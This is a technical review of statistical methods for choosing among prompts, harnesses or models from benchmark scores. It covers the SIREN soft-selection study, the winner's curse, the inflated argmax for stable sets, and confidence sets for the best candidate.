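Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of soft and hard selection on real benchmark answers, in a test of their own protocol, SIREN. The second version of their study, dated 10 November 2026, adds a reanalysis that changes the meaning of the main result. It also corrects the figure for the simplest competing method on Math questions with one of the prompt tuners, which the first version had calculated from only the first column of the score table.

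### The SIREN experiment

The test used Math and Law questions from MMLU-Pro. In each subject, Zhang and colleagues used 100 questions to tune prompts and kept the rest (1,251 in Math and 1,101 in Law) as the evaluation pool. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models that each fit on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They used two tuners, random search and the MIPROv2 optimiser from the DSPy software, in which the model writes its own candidate instructions. Each tuner had a budget of 500,000, 1.5 million, 3 million or 6.5 million tokens. Each tuning run produced a fixed shortlist of ten prompts (random search) or six (DSPy). The two subjects, two tuners, eleven models and four budgets gave 176 cases.

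In every case, four methods turned the same stored answers into one figure for the tuned system:

- The naive maximum is the top prompt's score on the whole pool.
- One partition with argmax picks the top prompt on half of the pool and reports its score on the other half.
- Ten partitions with argmax does this ten times and averages the held-out scores.
- SIREN also uses ten half partitions, but weights the prompts by softmax at τ = 1.

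Zhang and colleagues compared each figure with a reference value. They also checked whether both fell on the same side of the untuned default prompt's score, since comparing with that score shows a developer whether tuning helped. The table shows the average absolute error in points and the number of cases, out of 176, in which both were on the same side.

| Method | Error against the soft rule's value | Right direction | Error against the method's own target | Right direction |
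|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive maximum | 1.85 | 109 | 0.22 | 165 |
| One partition, argmax | 1.67 | 121 | 1.28 | 126 |
| Ten partitions, argmax | 1.30 | 135 | 0.56 | 148 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 167 | 0.24 | 165 |

### Why the naive maximum looks both poor and accurate

The naive maximum has the same figures in the second and fourth columns, but its error is the largest in the second and the smallest in the fourth because the two columns use different references.

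The second column compares every method with the figure that SIREN's own rule gives after 100,000 random partitions of the same stored answers. SIREN's error is therefore the difference between using ten partitions and using 100,000. For ten prompts with accuracies near 27%, equal weights and a correlation of 0.5 between their marks, the formula for partition noise predicts that ten half partitions of 1,251 items leave an average absolute error of about 0.24 points, which matches the observed error.

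The naive maximum is far from this reference even when it measures the top prompt correctly, because the soft rule's value is lower than the top prompt's accuracy. For example, on Math with random search and the smallest budget, Phi-3.5, one of the eleven models, scored 19.2% with the default prompt and 23.4% with the top tuned prompt, while the soft rule's value was 17.5%. If ten prompts were equally good, the winning score would overstate the winner's accuracy by at most about 2.5 points on average, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole 4.2-point lead over the default. A developer who shipped the top prompt would probably have gained from tuning, but the comparison counts the naive maximum as wrong because the soft rule did worse than the default. The naive maximum got the direction wrong in 67 cases, and in all of them the top prompt scored at least as well as the default while the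 soft rule fell below it.

The reanalysis compares each method with a target that matches its own selection rule. For the naive maximum, the target is the accuracy of the prompt that argmax would pick on a fresh pool of questions. Zhang and colleagues simulated fresh pools by drawing 10,000 sets of questions, with replacement, from the observed ones. They treated each prompt's score on all the observed questions as its true accuracy. Against this target, the naive maximum was off by 0.22 points on average, and it got the direction right as often as SIREN.

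This result is less favourable to the naive maximum than it looks. If the observed scores are taken as the true accuracies, the winning score equals the winner's accuracy and there is no winner's curse to detect. The 0.22-point error is only the average regret from argmax sometimes picking a different prompt on a redrawn pool. The reanalysis therefore can't show how much the winning score would fall on new questions.

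The results for ten partitions with argmax, which averaged 0.44 points below their target, give a rough idea of that missing amount. When the whole pool counts as the truth, a prompt that was lucky on one half must have been unlucky on the other, so the selected prompt's held-out score is too low. A half's chance deviation from the whole pool has the same standard deviation, σ/√M, as the pool's deviation from an endless supply of questions. The naive maximum would therefore overstate the selected prompt's accuracy on new questions by about half a point, or slightly more, since observed gaps between prompts tend to exaggerate the true ones.

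SIREN's error of 0.24 points has a similar limitation, because both references use the same questions as the estimate and so leave out the noise from the choice of questions. For the average of ten prompts described above, that noise has a standard error of about 0.9 points. A second team using a different set of 1,251 Math questions would typically get a SIREN figure more than a point away from the first.

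### The weights at τ = 1 are almost equal

With τ = 1 and scores between 0 and 1, softmax barely distinguishes good prompts from bad ones. Suppose one prompt in a shortlist of ten scores 0.40 and the other nine score 0.30. The best prompt gets a weight of 0.109 and each of the others 0.099. The soft average is 0.311, while the plain average of the ten is 0.310. In general, when score differences are small compared with the temperature,

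soft average ≈ plain average + (variance of the scores)/τ

If the scores in a shortlist have a standard deviation of 5 points, the second term is only a quarter of a point at τ = 1.

The standard error of a score on 625 scoring items is about 1.8 points, so a temperature of τ = 1 is more than 50 standard errors. The rule that balances lost accuracy against optimism would give a temperature near 0.011 for ten prompts. A two-point lead multiplies a prompt's weight by about six at that temperature, compared with 1.02 at τ = 1. Éltető and colleagues used 0.01 in ATLAS, where scores also lie between 0 and 1.

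SIREN's figures on MMLU-Pro are therefore close to the average accuracy of the shortlist, and they can change for reasons unrelated to the best prompt. For example, when the budget for random search with Qwen2.5-7B on Math rose from 500,000 to 1.5 million tokens, the soft rule's value rose from 21.3% to 31.1%, while the top prompt's score rose only from 32.4% to 33.1%. The larger search evidently replaced very weak prompts lower in the shortlist. The default prompt scored 32.5%, so a developer who read the soft rule's value for the smallest budget would conclude that tuning had lowered accuracy by 11 points, although the top prompt was about level with the default.

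The near-equal weights also limit what the experiment can show about partitions. At this temperature, a new partition leaves the weights almost unchanged. Scoring all ten prompts on all the questions and taking a plain average would be even steadier, because it needs no scoring part and so has no partition noise. The steadiness in this experiment comes from averaging the shortlist, and the results don't show that a softmax sharp enough to prefer better prompts would also be steady.

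The table shows the benefit of repeating partitions, because two of the methods use argmax and differ only in the number of partitions. Measured against each method's own target, the error fell from 1.28 points with one partition to 0.56 with ten. Switching from argmax to softmax with ten partitions lowered it further, to 0.24, but this also changed the target. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a soft rule on a single partition or a lower temperature on the MMLU-Pro answers. Their evidence for softmax at τ = 0.1 comes from simulations.

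### What the soft rule costs in accuracy

In two further experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy a developer loses by deploying the soft rule, which draws a prompt at random. Both experiments used Qwen3-8B on Law questions at the smallest budget.

The first experiment used nested cross-validation, which reruns the entire search for every test fold without using that fold's questions. Five folds with four random seeds each made 20 complete searches. Each search used 100 questions for tuning and another 200 for SIREN's weights and reported score. Zhang and colleagues then fixed the top prompt, the shortlist and the soft weights before looking at the roughly 220 test questions. On those questions, the top prompt averaged 32.38% and the soft rule 32.03%, which is 0.35 points lower. SIREN's reported score for the soft rule was 32.69%, 0.66 points above the rule's test result.

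In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on five different samples of 100 tuning questions, with two seeds each, and measured the results on 200 questions set aside as an audit. The top prompts averaged 35.20% and the soft rule averaged 34.40%, which is 0.80 points lower. When they added two more seeds per sample, the difference was 0.76 points.

These losses are too small for the experiments to measure well. On 200 questions, 0.80 points is less than two right answers. Zhang and colleagues report no confidence interval for the losses, but they give one for a related difference. They chose one search in advance to represent a team that tunes only once. The soft rule in that search scored 0.47 points below the average top prompt of all the searches, with a 95% interval from −2.98 to +1.89. With four seeds per sample, the difference was 0.34 points and the interval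 ran from −2.59 to +1.85. Both intervals include zero and losses of more than two points.

The main experiment suggests a larger loss from using the soft rule. Across 176 cases, the naive maximum averaged 1.85 points above the soft rule's value and 0.22 points above its own target, so the hard rule's target was about 1.6 points higher than the soft rule's. Some of this difference is luck, because the same stored answers were used to pick the prompts and to value them. Subtracting half a point for this optimism would still leave the top prompt more than a point ahead of a random draw. The average gap between the naive maximum and the soft rule's value ranged from 1.0 points for DSPy on Law to 3.1 for random search on Math. A nearly uniform draw loses a lot when the shortlist includes a few bad prompts, but almost nothing when all six prompts are similar.

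### Other subjects and computer code

Zhang and colleagues repeated the random-search experiment on Philosophy and Economics questions with the two smaller budgets, which added 44 cases. The errors were 2.91 points for the naive maximum, 2.88 for one partition with argmax, 2.02 for ten, and 0.32 for SIREN. These errors were again measured against the soft rule's value, so most of the naive maximum's error is the gap between the best prompt and the average one. SIREN got the direction right in 43 cases and the naive maximum in 19. The soft rule did worse than the untuned default in 40 of the 44 cases. In 25 of those 40, the top prompt scored at least as well as the default.

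The code-generation test used HumanEval+ Mini, a set of 164 programming tasks scored by running the submitted programs. The candidates were 18 versions of Qwen3-8B that differed only in sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are and is unrelated to the selector's τ. Each version wrote two programs per task, 5,904 in total. Zhang and colleagues then drew 100 tasks for development and 64 for reporting, kept the ten best versions on the development tasks, and repeated this with 164 different draws.

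All the errors were larger with so few reporting tasks. At the smaller budget, the naive maximum had an error of 2.61 points and the right direction in 64 of the 164 draws. The figures were 4.25 points and 73 draws for one partition with argmax, 1.91 points and 104 draws for ten partitions, and 1.39 points and 115 draws for SIREN. The larger budget gave almost the same results because the search had tried every version before it ran out of tokens.

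SIREN's error was about a quarter lower than repeated argmax's here, compared with four fifths lower on MMLU-Pro. The ten retained versions were probably close in accuracy, which brings the hard and soft rules' values closer together and makes the comparison fairer. An average signed error can also mislead, as it did for one partition, where it was only +0.12 points because figures that were several points too high or too low cancelled out.

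### Scoring only part of the table

A developer can also run the model fewer times by scoring each prompt on only some of the questions. PromptEval, which Zhang and colleagues compared with SIREN, scores a random fraction of the prompt-question pairs. It then fits a Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the prompt's quality minus the question's difficulty, and uses it to fill in the missing scores.

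On Math with DSPy prompts, PromptEval's estimate was more than 8 points below the soft reference when it scored 5% of the table, and about 5 points below when it scored 10%. With so little data, PromptEval's model pulls its estimates for strong prompts towards the average. At 20% and above, the estimate was 1.3 to 2.0 points above the reference, and with the full table it equals the naive maximum.

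For a developer who wants to know how good the best prompt is, the full-table maximum is a more useful comparison for these figures than the soft reference. With a fifth of the table, PromptEval came within half a point of that maximum on average at every budget in this setting. It was much less reliable on Law with random search, where the average figures differed by 1.4 to 5.8 points. The reduction in model runs is therefore attractive, but a developer can't rely on the result without checking it on some fully scored prompts.

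### How far the SIREN results apply

The eleven models answered between about 13% and 40% of the Math and Law questions correctly. Stronger models have less noisy scores on the same questions, with a standard error about a third lower at 90% accuracy than at 27%. But the gaps between prompts may also be smaller for strong models, and the experiment gives no evidence about which effect is larger.

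The 176 cases are also far from independent. They use only two sets of questions, and the same eleven models appear with every tuner and budget. An unusual set of Law questions would affect 88 cases. The same team designed the protocol, chose the competing methods and ran the test. Hu and Tang discuss SIREN as one of the two studies closest to their own, but they test different rules.

The shortlists stayed fixed after each search, as SIREN requires. The two experiments that reran the search show how results vary between shortlists, but only for one model and one subject. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended searches to future work.

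### What small validation sets do to the choice

Most other experiments from 2025 and 2026 keep hard selection and change the scores it uses. They measure how much accuracy hard selection loses, which limits how much a softer rule could recover.

Viakhirev and colleagues also ran their eight Qwen configurations on two more benchmarks. With 64 shared items, argmax lost 0.4 points of accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 0.9 on the competition problems of MATH-500, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. Any other rule for choosing one of the eight could have improved accuracy by at most these amounts. When each configuration was scored on its own separate set of only eight items, the loss on MMLU-Pro rose to 2.5 points, while the top score exceeded the best configuration's accuracy by a much larger 18.9 points.

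A prompt optimiser can also use validation items to decide whether to keep a rewrite. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested whether this helps by rejecting rewrites that make the prompt worse or by giving the search several chances to find a good one. On Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, it compared 40 runs that always accepted the newest rewrite with 15 runs of each of several validated versions. Choosing the best of five rewrites on validation items beat the runs that always accepted the newest rewrite (p = 0.0014), but checking a single rewrite against the current prompt did not (p = 0.44). On this task, the benefit came mainly from having more rewrites to choose from. In many of the paper's other experiments, validation brought no improvement.

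Hu and Tang tried to improve on argmax with stricter rules for accepting prompt rewrites. Their baseline, greedy acceptance, keeps the best rewrite whenever it scores above the current prompt. Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the items and keeps it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half. A Bayes gate shrinks the measured gains using pilot data on typical rewrites, and accepts a rewrite only if its expected improvement is still positive. In a preregistered study, neither stricter rule gave better final accuracy than greedy acceptance over whole runs.

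These searches were noisy enough that stricter rules seemed promising. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace. On held-out questions, the best rewrite's lead over its generation's average was 1% to 51% as large as the lead measured on 16 items. Stricter rules did not help, possibly because later rewrites already had to beat the current prompt's inflated score, though Hu and Tang's experiments don't isolate the cause.

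The same statistical shrinkage did correct the reported numbers. In one set of recorded runs, the winners' advantages measured on 16 items were 5.0 points too high on average. After shrinkage, they were within 0.6 points of the held-out values. A larger selection set improved the final prompts only on TREC, a question-classification task, and not on GSM8K.

The statistic used to rank prompts may also matter less than other design choices. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) studies prompts tuned to improve accuracy on the group of examples where a model does worst. It compares 72 ways of picking the final prompt, combining six selection statistics, two ways of allocating the validation budget, three rules for ties, and either a penalty for long prompts or none. For each method, it draws the validation examples 200 times and counts how often the selected prompt beats the original on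 the test set. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the length penalty accounted for 92.2% of the variation in this frequency between methods, and the selection statistic for 1.6%. None of the 72 methods produced a statistically significant improvement on CivilComments, so the methods differed only in how often the selected prompt looked better.

### Choosing which items to score

Miyai and colleagues' search method, Task-CoEvolve, scores each new harness on a fresh subset of the validation items, favouring items that some earlier harnesses passed and others failed. Items that every harness passes don't help distinguish between them. Because the subsets differ in difficulty, the method corrects each score using each item's probability of being included. It still selects by argmax, choosing the harness with the highest corrected score.

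They compared it with the full search and with two simpler ways of using a subset, on the text-classification tasks described earlier. The accuracies in the table are averages over three runs on held-out test examples, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

| Items used per harness | Share of the 130 items | Items scored in the search | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 7,800 | 48.6 ± 0.8 |
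| One fixed subset | 7% | 480 | 45.2 ± 3.2 |
| New random subset each round | 7% | 480 | 47.0 ± 2.2 |
| Task-CoEvolve | 7% | 480 | 47.6 ± 0.9 |
| One fixed subset | 20% | 1,560 | 47.2 ± 0.6 |
| New random subset each round | 20% | 1,560 | 48.2 ± 0.5 |
| Task-CoEvolve | 20% | 1,560 | 49.3 ± 0.8 |

Using a new subset in each round did better than using a fixed one at both subset sizes, as one would expect if a search overfits the items it sees repeatedly. But the differences are small compared with the spread over three runs, especially at 7%, and Task-CoEvolve's 0.7-point lead over the full search is also within the noise. The safer conclusion is that scoring a fifth of the items did not measurably reduce accuracy.

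On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, Task-CoEvolve used a fifth of the full search's evaluations and scored 61.8% with one model and 41.6% with another. The full search scored 62.9% and 42.7%, one more task in each case. These results are weaker evidence because the final scores come from the same 89 tasks that guided the search.

Selected candidates usually score lower on items that weren't used in the search. In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues found that the final harness's hidden-test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search in 115 of 162 runs. They point out that a difference between the validation and test tasks could also cause this, so the count doesn't measure the winner's curse alone.

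*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) compared two ways of choosing the final harness in 16 Meta-Harness searches, by best score on the search items or by best score on separate validation items. Choosing by validation score gave better results on the test items in some settings but didn't reliably prevent overfitting.

### Choosing without validation scores

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, chose between trained models without validation labels. He trained each candidate method on two separate halves of the data and picked the one whose predictions changed least between them. The study tests ordinary classifiers trained on data with wrong labels, not language models, but it compares one partition with several. The selection rule assumes that every candidate is flexible enough to fit its training data, because a method that always gives the same wrong answer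 would also look stable.

On 15 real data sets, this rule had 60% less regret than selection on one held-out part and 44% less than two-fold cross-validation. These figures imply that two-fold cross-validation had about 29% less regret than selection on one held-out part. The rule did about as well as five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation. In these experiments, using more than one partition improved the choice as well as the reported score. Frozen prompts with stored answers would not benefit in the same way, because nothing is retrained on each half and a developer can rank the prompts on the whole pool.

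### Flaws that held-out items share

Even a correctly held-out score can lead to choosing the wrong candidate if the same flaw appears in every split of the benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* found a mathematics benchmark with the same quirk in the answer options of its search, validation and test items. A harness that exploited the quirk scored higher on all three sets without any improvement in mathematical reasoning. The strong model that wrote the harnesses had also put its knowledge of the benchmark into them, and the weaker model running them could use it.

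A harness can also raise its held-out score by calling the model more often. On CREATE, another benchmark in the study, extra calls improved both the search and the test scores. Comparing test scores alone doesn't distinguish a harness that scores higher by making more calls from one that does better with the same number.

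## When should the answer be several candidates instead of one?

A selector can also return several candidates and leave the final choice to the developer. The simplest such rule always returns the top k, however clearly the scores separate the candidates. A top-2 rule leaves out one of three nearly tied leaders, and it adds an unneeded second candidate when one leader is clearly ahead.

Better rules let the number of candidates vary and provide one of two guarantees. A confidence set contains the best candidate with a stated probability, such as 95%. A stable set shares at least one candidate with the set that the same rule would return if one test item were removed. Stability does not guarantee quality, since a rule that always returns C is perfectly stable even though C is the worst of the three candidates in the running example.

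### Stable sets and the inflated argmax

*Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2025) introduced a rule, the inflated argmax, for programs that label images. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (Adrian, Soloff and Willett, 2025) applied it to model selection by treating each candidate as a label. The rule converts the candidates' win frequencies w, measured over many random subsamples of the items, into a set of candidates. A number ε controls how readily the rule includes candidates in the set.

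For each candidate k, let R_k be the region of weights in which k clearly wins, with a lead of at least ε/√2 over every other candidate:

R_k = {v : v_k ≥ v_j + ε/√2 for every j ≠ k}

The set includes candidate k if a small change in the weights w would make k a clear winner. Specifically, the straight-line distance from w to R_k, the region of weights where k clearly wins, must be less than ε.

Suppose A, B and C score 0.30, 0.29 and 0.25 on 500 items. If their errors are independent, their win frequencies over random halves of those items are about 0.63, 0.36 and 0.01. At ε = 0.4, a clear win for B requires a lead of 0.4/√2 = 0.283 over A. The smallest change that gives B this lead moves 0.276 from A's frequency to B's. Both frequencies change by 0.276, so the distance is 0.276 × √2 = 0.391. This is less than 0.4, so B joins A in the set. At ε = 0.35, the same calculation gives a distance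 of 0.366, which is more than 0.35, so the set contains only A. B joins once A's lead of 0.27 is smaller than ε/√2, which happens when ε exceeds about 0.38. C joins only at about 0.98.

With a margin of ε/√2, two sets of weights less than ε apart always give overlapping answers. To prove this for two candidates, suppose one set of weights returns only A and another returns only B. A's weight is at least ε/√2 above B's in the first set and at least ε/√2 below it in the second, so the difference between the two weights changes by at least √2·ε. Moving the weights a distance of d changes that difference by at most √2·d, so the two sets are at least ε apart.

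A simpler rule would return every candidate within ε/√2 of the top weight. It also guarantees overlap, and it matches the inflated argmax when there are two candidates. With many candidates, it tends to return larger sets. When Soloff and colleagues drew random weights for 100 labels, the inflated argmax returned sets less than half as large on average. They also proved that the inflated argmax returns a single candidate whenever any other rule with the same overlap property does, if that rule ignores the candidates' names and always includes the top candidate. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) extends the method to a top-k list, which suits a developer who wants several prompts for the next round of a search.

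### What the guarantee is worth with 500 items

The stability theorem covers any way of picking a winner on each subsample and any data set, with no assumption that the items are independent. Take m items, K candidates and B random subsamples, and let ρ be the share of the items in each subsample. For each item, consider the chance that the set computed without it has no candidate in common with the original set. The average of this chance over all m items is at most

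δ = (1/ε²) × (1 − 1/K) × ( (1/(m − 1)) × ρ/(1 − ρ) + 16e²/B )

where e is 2.718. If the subsamples are drawn with replacement and contain b items, ρ is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^b instead. The proof has two steps. Averaging over subsamples limits how many items can move the weights by ε or more, and the overlap property takes care of all the other items.

With 500 items, three candidates, half-size subsamples and ε = 0.38, the first term in the last bracket is 1/499. If B were unlimited, δ would be 0.0093, so at most four of the 500 items could produce a contradictory set. The rule still returns only A at ε = 0.38. To be certain that no single item could produce a contradictory set, a developer needs δ below 1/500. That requires ε of about 0.82, and the rule then returns A and B.

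The term 16e²/B changes the picture, because 16e² is about 118. The table shows δ at ε = 0.38 for different numbers of subsamples.

| Subsamples B | Bound δ |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.064 |
| 100,000 | 0.015 |
| Unlimited | 0.009 |

The two terms in the bracket are equal at about 59,000 subsamples. With stored answers, a developer can run a million. But the theorem also covers whole procedures, such as a prompt search that writes its own candidates. Each subsample would then need a new search, and running 59,000 searches to stabilise one choice is impractical.

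The guarantee is also rather weak for a frozen shortlist. As with Lei's tuning rule, dropping one item can't overturn A's lead of five right answers, although a fresh set of items often would. Dropping an item can change the argmax only when the leaders are tied or nearly tied. If A and B tied and the developer broke the tie in A's favour, dropping any of the roughly 105 items that only A got right would make B the winner.

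### Tests on equations and protein networks

Stable sets are more useful when the candidates come from fitting the data, since losing one observation can then change the result completely. Adrian and colleagues tested this on the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall together. They simulated 100 data sets with 21 noisy time points each. They then used a method called SINDy to try to recover the equations by choosing a few terms from a list that included each population, its square and the product of the two. Several of these terms rise and fall almost together, so a small change in the data can make SINDy choose a different combination.

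For each data set, they dropped one time point at a time and counted how often the new answer shared no model with the old one. They also scored accuracy, giving full credit for returning only the true equations, half credit for a set of two that included them, and so on. Rules that returned one model, including argmax on the win frequencies, were less stable than rules that could return several. At similar levels of worst-case instability, the inflated argmax returned smaller sets than top-k and had higher accuracy scores. One comparison tuned each rule to an accuracy score of about 0.3, so even the most stable rule often failed to return the true equations alone.

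They also looked for links among 11 proteins, using measurements from 759 cells. Here each candidate was a whole network of links, and there was only one data set. The table gives the share of cells whose removal led to a contradictory answer.

| Rule | Share of cells | Average number of networks returned |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax on the full data | 0.453 | 1.00 |
| Argmax on win frequencies | 0.112 | 1.00 |
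| Top two by win frequency | 0.008 | 2.00 |
| Inflated argmax, ε = 0.02 | 0.008 | 1.58 |

Adrian and colleagues chose ε to make the inflated argmax as stable as the top-two rule, so its advantage is that it returns a smaller set. The two leading networks won 9.31% and 8.54% of the subsamples and differed by a single link, so a biologist can see what to measure next. A rule that kept every link found in at least half of the subsamples returned one network and was nearly as stable, at 0.013. That rule can't be used to choose between whole language models, because they have no links to recombine.

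The theorem doesn't explain these results. At the settings of the protein experiment, with 10,000 large subsamples, δ is about 69, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1. The finite-B bound is also uninformative for the image-labelling test by Soloff and colleagues, which used 60,000 training images and 1,000 subsamples. The bound there is about 43, although the observed instability was zero on all 10,000 test images. The inflated argmax has been much more stable in practice than the theorem guarantees, but a developer who uses a modest number of subsamples is relying on experience with other data.

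### Sets that probably contain the best candidate

A confidence set requires assumptions about where the items came from, usually that they are independent draws from one population. The developer wants to know which candidates could be the best on that whole population, and a confidence set addresses that question.

The best-known version is the model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011. It starts with every candidate and tests whether they are all equally good. If the test rejects this, the method removes the worst performer and tests the rest again. It stops at the first test that doesn't reject, and the remaining candidates form the set. The method is designed to give at least a 95% probability that the set contains every candidate tied for best.

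In *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, Kim and Ramdas (2025) describe a gap in Hansen and colleagues' proof and credit the statistician Johanna Ziegel with noticing it. The proof assumes that each test works for any group of candidates fixed in advance, but the procedure applies the tests to groups already selected using the data. The method may still work well in practice, and it rarely excluded a best candidate in Kim and Ramdas's simulations. But with 100 candidates and 1,000 observations, the standard software took 633 seconds, compared with about 0.01 seconds for the simplest alternatives.

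Candidates can tie for best, so "contains the best with 95% probability" may mean that the set contains at least one of the tied candidates, each of them considered separately, or all of them at once. The last is the hardest to achieve. Kim and Ramdas simulated 100 candidates, 20 of them tied for best. A set built to include each tied candidate with 95% probability held an average of 19 candidates but included all 20 in only about 60% of runs. A developer who needs one good model can accept a set that misses some of the tied candidates. An organisation that publishes a list of joint winners probably shouldn't, because its list would often leave out a joint winner.

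### Comparing each candidate with its rivals

A basic confidence set needs only pairwise tests. In the first example, A, B and C got 148, 153 and 121 of 500 items right, with independent errors. We compare each model with its two rivals and drop it if it trails either one by at least 1.96 standard errors. The threshold is 1.96 instead of 1.645 because there are two comparisons. C trails B by 6.4 points, or 2.27 standard errors, so we drop it. A trails B by 0.34 standard errors, so the set contains both A and B.

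The required gap grows with the number of comparisons, so this method is less able to rule out weaker candidates when the shortlist is long. Comparing each candidate only with its best rival would require a smaller gap, but the developer doesn't know which rival is best. Choosing the rival with the highest score on the same items brings back the winner's curse, and the test would reject candidates that are as good as any other.

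*Winners with Confidence*, by Zhang and colleagues (not the SIREN team), avoids this in two stages. For each item i, it scores the rivals only on the other items, so luck on item i can't affect which rival is chosen. Picking the top rival each time is still not enough, because when two rivals are nearly tied, replacing one item can switch the pick, and the test statistic is then no longer approximately normal. In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 100 items, the statistic's distribution was lopsided with a long tail.

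So they compare the candidate with a weighted average of all its rivals, using softmax weights. If X_ik is candidate k's mark on item i, and q_ij is the weight of rival j computed without item i, then the test statistic for k is

T_k = (1/(σ_k√m)) × Σ_i ( Σ_{j≠k} q_ij·X_ij − X_ik )

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the difference in brackets. Candidate k stays in the set if T_k is below 1.645. Testing C at τ = 0.1 gives weights of 0.475 for A and 0.525 for B. Their average score is 0.301, which is 2.46 standard errors above C's, so C drops out more clearly than it did in the comparison with B alone. Averaging two independent rivals removes some of their noise. For A, the rivals are B and C, whose weighted average is 0.284, below A's own score of 0.296, and A stays.

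The weights must not be too sharp, because very sharp weights amount to picking the top rival. The temperature therefore has to shrink more slowly than 1/√m, as in Lei's test. Weights that are too even let weak rivals into the average, which makes the comparison too easy and leaves poor candidates in the set. They can't make the set invalid, though, since an average of rivals is never better than the best rival. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making the weights sharper or more even than their automatic tuning rule set them. When all the candidates were tied, coverage stayed near 95% until the weights were about twice as sharp as the rule's setting, and then fell. Less sharp weights only made the set larger.

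### Long shortlists and close relatives

Kim and Ramdas avoid weighting by splitting the items. On one half, they find the rival that looks hardest for candidate k to beat, and on the other half they run an ordinary one-sided test of k against that rival. If k is the best, no rival is better, so the test is valid even if another rival is harder to beat.

Splitting reduces precision. In the running example, if C still trailed B by 6.4 points on a test half of 250 items, the gap would be 1.61 standard errors, just under the threshold of 1.645, and C would stay on the list. Splitting helps when the list of candidates is longer. In simulations where the additional candidates were clearly worse but very noisy, the weighted method excluded a slightly inferior candidate most often when there were 10 candidates. With hundreds, it almost never did so, probably because the weak candidates together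 took too much of the weight. The split test lost only a little power.

Kim and Ramdas also proved that no valid method can do much better in general. Whether a method can exclude a candidate depends on how far it trails the best one and on c, the number of confusing rivals. These are rivals that noise could make look best, but that are too close to the candidate under test to expose it. With n items in each half, their method reliably excludes a candidate whose gap is well above

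√(max(1, log c)/n)

and no valid method can reliably exclude one whose gap is well below it. They call this local minimax optimality, because the limit adapts to how hard the particular shortlist is. It describes how the detectable gap scales with n, and leaves room for constant factors such as the loss from splitting.

Both teams analysed two classroom competitions in which students submitted classifiers and the instructor scored them on a common test set. Kim and Ramdas report the average sizes of the 95% sets, and for their own method they average over 50 random splits.

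| Method | 2023: 44 models, 183 items | 2024: 39 models, 1,236 items |
|---|---|---|
| Model confidence set | 43 | 37 |
| Pairwise tests with Bonferroni correction | 41 | 30 |
| Softmax-weighted rivals | 32.6 | 25.5 |
| Repeated split test | 17.4 | 19.9 |

A smaller set is better only if it still contains the best model. Nobody knows which model that is in practice, but simulations can show how often a method excludes it. In one kind of simulated setting, the softmax-weighted method wrongly excluded a best candidate 6% to 7% of the time instead of 5%, while the split tests stayed close to 5%. The model confidence set produces larger sets partly because it has the harder goal of including every tied model. Still, a set that keeps 43 of 44 models gives the instructor almost no information, and with only 183 items, even the method with the smallest sets could not reduce the candidates to a handful.

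The proof by Zhang and colleagues may also not cover similar candidates, because it assumes that no candidate's marks are nearly a combination of the others'. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that this assumption can fail when candidates are highly correlated, as fitted models with neighbouring settings often are. Prompts that paraphrase each other are another example. But the test by Kim and Ramdas allows correlations arbitrarily close to one, as long as the two candidates' marks differ on some items. If two prompts get identical marks on every item, the developer should treat them as one candidate.

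Correlation can also make the set harder to interpret, because a model may drop out while a lower-scoring one stays in. Suppose B scores 0.306 and a paraphrase of B scores 0.286, with a correlation of 0.95 between their marks. The 2-point gap is about three standard errors, so the paraphrase drops out. An unrelated model that scores 0.280 stays in because it trails B by only 0.9 standard errors. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in the 2023 competition. It is not a mistake, because the data show that the paraphrase is worse than B but don't show that the unrelated model is.

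### What to do with the set

The usual advice is to choose the member of the set that is best on some other measure, such as cost, speed or safety record. In *Cross-Validation With Confidence*, Lei (2019) developed a set of this kind for cross-validation, which tends to favour models that are slightly too complex. Lei explains in the later review that taking the simplest model in the set finds the right variables in classical regression problems where ordinary cross-validation fails. This gives a firmer basis to the old rule of thumb of picking the simplest model within one standard deviation of the best.

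The advice is riskier for a language-model product, because a candidate's place in the set shows only that the results don't rule it out, not that it is nearly as good as the leader. Suppose A is cheaper than B in the first example. A trails by one point, but the one-sided 95% limit on B's true lead is 1 + 1.645 × 2.9, or about 5.8 points. With 10,000 items and the same scores, the limit would be 2.1 points. A developer who wants to save money by choosing the cheaper model should decide beforehand how much accuracy the saving is worth, and compare the limit with that figure.

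Collecting more items is the only way to break a tie on accuracy itself. The developer needs to run the new items only on the candidates in the set, which would have halved the number of model runs per new item after the 2024 competition. If the developer computes a 95% set in each of two rounds, using separate items, the best candidate stays in both sets with a probability of at least about 90%. Checking again after every new batch adds another chance of a false exclusion each time. Kim and Ramdas mention Arnold and colleagues' sequential version of the model confidence set, which allows for such repeated checks when scores are bounded, as accuracies are.

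The remaining option is to report a tie. A leaderboard could put A and B in joint first place and C in third, which reflects the evidence better than ranking them by scores to one decimal place. A tie means that the benchmark's items didn't separate A and B, though a larger benchmark may.

### Only one candidate can ship

When a product needs one model and the candidates cost the same and differ only in accuracy, returning several candidates only postpones the decision, because the top scorer has the lowest average regret. Adrian and colleagues, however, want to learn from the chosen model, and a scientist who reports one set of equations when six fit equally well misleads the reader.

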